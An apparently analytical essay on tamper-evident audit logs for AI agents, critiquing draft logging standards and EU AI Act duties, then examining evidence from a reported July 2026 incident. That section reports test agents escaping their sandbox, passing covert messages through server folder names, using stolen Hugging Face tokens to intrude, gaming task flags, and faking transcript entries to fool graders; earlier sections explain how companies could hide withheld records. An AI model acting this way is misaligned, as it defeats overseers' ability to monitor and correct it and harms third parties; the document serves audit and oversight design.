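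Because of these checks, the custodian's log never contains a gap. Suppose the emails in runs A, B and C have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the company withholds number 1. The custodian rejects number 2, and the company must either submit run B's email or sign run C's email again as number 1, which takes only a moment. A company can therefore withhold a record before registration and reuse its number, without leaving the gap that Emirdag writes would be evidence of suppression. Letting the custodian assign the numbers does not help, because a record that never arrives doesn't get one. The draft also doesn't require the custodian to keep rejected submissions, which might reveal such an attempt.

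The custodian also rejects a record if the company's software captured it more than 300 seconds before submission. The company could still wait to see how a test turns out before submitting a record, because it supplies the capture time and the draft sets no limit on the delay between an action and its capture. For example, it could wait a day, then claim that its software had only just captured the email, while giving the true time of sending.

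Emirdag compares the chain hash in a receipt to a Merkle inclusion proof. The receipt shows that the custodian admitted the record at a certain position, but checking it against a much later head is slow, as with any hash chain.

### Redaction receipts

The SCITT draft lets the company remove sensitive values before it signs a record. For each removed value, the company adds a redaction receipt with the field's name, the time, the SHA-256 hash of the original value and the policy that required the removal. The chain covers the redacted version, so anyone can verify the chain without the original values. An authorized auditor who later obtains an original value can check it against the hash in the receipt.

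The hash has no salt, so these receipts can reveal what the company removed. A payment card number usually has 16 digits. The first six identify the issuer and the last four often appear on shop receipts, which leaves six unknown digits, or a million combinations. One digit is a checksum, which rules out nine in ten of these and leaves 100,000. The slow Python program from earlier could test them all in about five seconds. The custodian holds the signed records and could do this without the company's permission. Mih's disclosure profile avoids the problem by salting every hidden field.

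The custodian must reject records of payments, credit decisions and regulated data access unless they contain at least one redaction receipt. A company could meet this condition by removing one harmless field and leaving the sensitive ones readable. The condition doesn't apply to ordinary emails.

### Recorders and deletions in the Agent Audit Trail

Sharif's draft has more detailed rules about when software should write a record. In a high-risk system, an action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, needs one record before it happens and another afterwards. The recorder itself sets each record's label for this. A false label violates the rules, but an auditor can't detect it from the record alone.

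For agents with stronger identity checks, Sharif recommends that an independent component write the records, arguing that it would have no incentive to omit or change them. But in the draft's example, the payment agent and the gateway that records its actions both belong to one company, Acme. The gateway is therefore independent of the agent but not of Acme, which could have a strong incentive to change the log. Sharif gives better advice on storage, recommending that someone other than the agent's operator control the append-only copy. But Sharif's examples of who could do this include a compliance team, which may work for the same company.

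When a company deletes a record for privacy reasons, it puts a "tombstone" in its place. The next record still contains the deleted record's hash, which no longer matches. The tombstone therefore stores the old hash, and the verifier is supposed to accept the mismatch. However, the draft's verification procedure does not mention tombstones and treats every mismatch as tampering, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same log.

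No hash covers the rest of the tombstone either, so the company can change the fields for the deletion reason and the original action type without breaking the chain. If it deleted run B's email, it could relabel the tool call as an error. The original signature stays in the tombstone but does not help, because it covers content that no longer exists. A chain that covers only commitments to the payloads avoids these problems.

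The tombstone can also keep an unsalted hash of the deleted content. Sharif's records can include a random value of at least 128 bits to detect repeated requests, but this value cannot serve as a salt because it is readable in the record and is not part of the content hash.

### The standing of these documents

No standards body has approved any of the five designs. The papers *aiAuthZ* and *Right to History* each have a single author, who also built the software. Kuan controls halo-record's format, although anyone can implement it. His package was advertised as having about 3,800 lines of code, which a reader could finish in an afternoon, but by August Help Net Security counted about 5,300.

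Sharif's and Emirdag's documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless replaced. Emirdag's expires on 15 October 2026 and Sharif's on 19 February 2027. Sharif's draft is marked "Standards Track", but this is only the status Sharif hopes for. Emirdag's draft takes its record format from VERIDIC's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026), which is at version 0.1 and leaves storage, access control and key management to implementers.

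IETF working group drafts conventionally have "ietf" in their names, while individual drafts have the author's name. The general SCITT architecture is a working group draft, but Emirdag's application of it to agents is not. AIMS, a working group draft on managing the identities of AI agents, requires tamper-evident audit records. Vendors also use "tamper-evident" for a hash chain that only they hold, so a buyer should still ask who holds the checkpoints.

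### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, identify substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system.

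Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't prescribe a log format or mention hash chains, signatures, sequence numbers, outside checkpoints or independent recorders. Their wording would allow a company to keep an ordinary text file on its own server. Authorities can request the logs, but the articles give them no technical means of discovering that a company has edited the file or left out a run. Emirdag's summary of Article 12 as "tamper-resistant logging" therefore adds a requirement that is not in the law.

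Article 12 specifies in detail what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Sharif's compliance checklist wrongly applies this list to every high-risk system. It also maps the reference database, which might be a collection of faces, to the agent's name and version number. The checklist includes a duty to follow recognized standards, but Article 12 of the final law contains no such duty.

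An agent that emails sales forecasts would normally not be high-risk, so these articles would not require a log of its actions. Even for a high-risk agent, the Act mostly excludes testing before the agent goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. The provider's technical documentation must contain test logs and all test reports, signed by the people responsible. A provider that omitted run B would probably break this rule, but the people who sign the reports may be its own employees.

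Zhang suggests that private individuals could use *Right to History* to meet the Act's requirements for agents on their own computers. Most would have no such duty, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The maximum fine for breaching the logging duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Zhang gives it as €35 million or 7%, which is the limit for prohibited uses of AI.

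The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as toys. Sharif's draft of 19 August still gives the original date.

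### Two standards for logging

Technical standards could supply some of the detail that the Act leaves out. If a European standard covers a requirement and the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirement. A company can also comply without following the standard.

Two standards deal directly with logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Sharif claims that the *Agent Audit Trail* supports both, but describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems. That description fits a different standard, ISO/IEC 5338, so buyers can't rely on Sharif's mapping as evidence that a log meets ISO/IEC 24970.

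## The evidence available after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, asks each agent to attack a program through one particular flaw, and some of its tasks appear to be impossible. The agents had no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact each other. OpenAI's technical report describes how they got around both limits through Artifactory, the server they installed software packages from. They used it to reach the internet and left each other messages in the names of its folders. One agent found login tokens belonging to users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, and shared them the same way. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied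 private data and source code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

The agents left a huge number of records, but it was hard to establish how complete these were and whether the agents had changed them.

### What each investigator received

Hugging Face and OpenAI each examined their own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, for an outside analysis. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote the resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

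| Investigator | Main records | Supplier | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | traces of the attack that it recovered | Hugging Face | no direct view of what agents did inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | transcripts, server and network logs, files the agents had stored elsewhere | mostly OpenAI | no published estimate of how much activity the records cover |
| METR and Redwood | about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | OpenAI | almost nothing from before 7 July, and nothing on the later attack on OpenAI's own systems |

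Hugging Face reports recovering about 17,600 actions (its daily totals add up to 17,613), the first dated 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The actual number may be higher, since this count includes only recovered actions.

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records agree on some important details. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. These matches are good evidence that both companies were looking at the same attack, but neither OpenAI's report nor METR's describes an action-by-action comparison of the transcripts with Hugging Face's server logs.

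METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, so they could not run it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about an agent's tools as useful to investigators. METR received activity logs in bulk but depended on OpenAI's staff for much of the rest.

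OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published analysis. METR says that OpenAI made no redactions important to the report's conclusions, apart from those the report points out. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

### How complete the transcripts were

At first, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them.

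METR warned that it might be missing important events, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address and the prefix the agents used for their messages. METR learned only from this larger set that agents had successfully faked some entries in their transcripts, which changed its findings.

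When METR repeated its test on the larger set, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of another six, but could not trace the last one. (Its detailed breakdown of the six adds up to seven.) METR concludes that the set covers the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share of activity covered runs from about 86% to 97%.

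This test starts from messages on the board, so it could not detect deleted messages or an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there. Agents sometimes exchanged files elsewhere, including through Hugging Face datasets, though METR believes this was a small minority of their communication.

Many of the known losses have ordinary causes. When an agent's container (the isolated environment it worked in) reset, the most recent part of the agent's transcript disappeared. METR estimates that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Other transcripts stop too early. In one case, a background program was still posting messages about three and a half hours after its agent's transcript ended. METR thinks the end of that transcript is probably missing, but the agent may have finished and left the program running.

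The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but the times of individual actions were never recorded. METR estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

OpenAI replaced the Artifactory server on 6 July and told METR that this had erased the messages on an earlier board. OpenAI also reports that it preserved the old server's storage, so an investigator might still be able to recover the messages. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

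### Transcripts that agents altered

The agents had a reason to tamper with their transcripts. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string called a flag, and the agents had worked out how to calculate flags without attacking the program. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had no such check, but at least 20% of the agents in METR's set showed a clear interest in tampering.

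Some agents broke out of their containers and interfered with the software that carried out their tool calls. By 11 July, they could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found faked calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were obvious, small-scale tests, and the transcripts showed the commands that set up the faking.

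OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. On a plain reading, this conflicts with METR's finding of the false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. OpenAI may have meant that no agent rewrote a log after the fact, which would fit METR's evidence. In that case, the logging software correctly recorded the false output that the tool returned. METR's analysis does not address the conflict. Redwood Research notes that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and that confirming its claims was outside their scope.

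Agents also tried to change existing records by editing log files inside their containers. These edits did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI produced by a different mechanism. METR found no case in which an agent edited or deleted an earlier transcript entry or a message on the board.

METR could not rule out that agents had changed the message board. The agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on 13 July, a week before OpenAI copied the board, so they had an opportunity to change it. The access is not evidence that they did, and METR saw little reason for them to try.

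Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading in its search for tampering. The model missed some faked calls, including those of the agent that started the message board. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie.

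### Whether the reports prove their records complete

Neither report can prove that the transcript set is complete, that the entries are unchanged, or that the displayed commands are the ones that ran. METR concedes most of this in its report, which says that some activity is missing, that some commands are fake, and that METR cannot rule out undetected edits. OpenAI assured METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction, but neither report mentions a hash chain or outside checkpoint that would let anyone check.

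Some of the evidence can be checked, so the criticism goes too far if it means that nobody can verify anything. The first set of transcripts failed METR's sampling test, which shows that transcripts don't pass it automatically. METR also checked the estimated times against clock readings in the transcripts, as well as against the 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. A detailed comparison of Hugging Face's records with the transcripts could provide another check.

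There is good evidence of lost records and small-scale tampering by agents, but no comparable evidence that OpenAI removed or edited transcripts to mislead METR. The first set of transcripts was badly incomplete, but OpenAI helped measure the shortfall and then supplied a much larger set. The initial gap is therefore weak evidence of concealment, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI withheld nothing.

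### What better logs could have settled

Suppose that OpenAI had sent every transcript entry to a sequencer outside the agents' reach. Each run would have had a hash chain with opening and closing records, all ExploitGym runs would have shared one global sequence, and an outside witness would have received a checkpoint every hour.

| Uncertain point | Run chains | Global numbers | Outside checkpoints | Hugging Face's server logs |
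|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did METR have every relevant transcript? | show gaps and early endings within a run | show missing runs, but not whether they matter | expose records removed later | show requests that match no transcript |
| Did agents change the message board before OpenAI copied it? | help only indirectly | help only indirectly | settle it only if they cover Artifactory's own log | no help for most messages |
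| Did the displayed commands really run? | no | no | no | help if the hidden command contacted Hugging Face |

**Missing transcripts.** OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so with global sequence numbers METR would have seen a huge number of missing records, most of them irrelevant. METR would also have needed to know which runs had used the message board or contacted Hugging Face. It could have learned this without seeing the transcripts if each envelope had included a salted yes-or-no field, like the one for outside recipients in the email test.

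Run chains would have answered smaller questions. Records stored outside the container would have survived a reset. A closing record would have shown whether the agent with the background program had finished. METR could not explain why many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and the agents' closing records could have included the reason.

Hugging Face's server logs could have revealed an attacking agent whose transcript was missing from METR's set. But agents sent many requests through other services, including a hacked customer sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing company. For those requests, the logs would show the other service's address, so an investigator would have to match each request to an agent by its time and content.

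The message board consisted of folders on a server, so a hash chain over the agents' transcripts would not have protected it from changes. An investigator could still check for deletions by looking for messages that appear in a transcript but not on the board. METR built a list of messages from the transcripts for another purpose and counted about 110,000 that seemed distinct, compared with just over 70,000 messages and files on the board. It attributes the difference to double counting and to messages that agents failed to post, for instance because they were too long, so the difference is not evidence of deletion.

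With a chained log of every write to Artifactory, investigators could have distinguished failed posts from deleted ones. With a checkpoint from 12 July, before the agents gained administrator access, they could also have compared the log with the copied board to find any earlier message that was changed or missing.

Some agents began signing their messages after one accidentally impersonated another on 13 July. METR counted 429 signed messages from 19 agents, less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 messages it identified. The signatures would not reveal whether a message had been deleted.

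**Faked commands.** As with the false aider records, a hash chain over the "SPOOFTEST" output would have passed verification, and sequence numbers and checkpoints would not have helped. OpenAI would have needed a separate record of the commands that really ran, made by a component the agents could not reach. That component would have had to run outside the virtual machines around the agents' containers, because agents had gained full control of those machines.

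Hugging Face's logs could have exposed some hidden commands. If a transcript showed only a harmless `echo` while Hugging Face logged a request from the same agent, the two records would conflict. A hidden command that only changed a file inside OpenAI would not appear in Hugging Face's logs.

OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's logs, but it reports that the agents had full control of at least one Hugging Face production machine. They could have altered any logs stored only there. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that the agents changed Hugging Face's logs.
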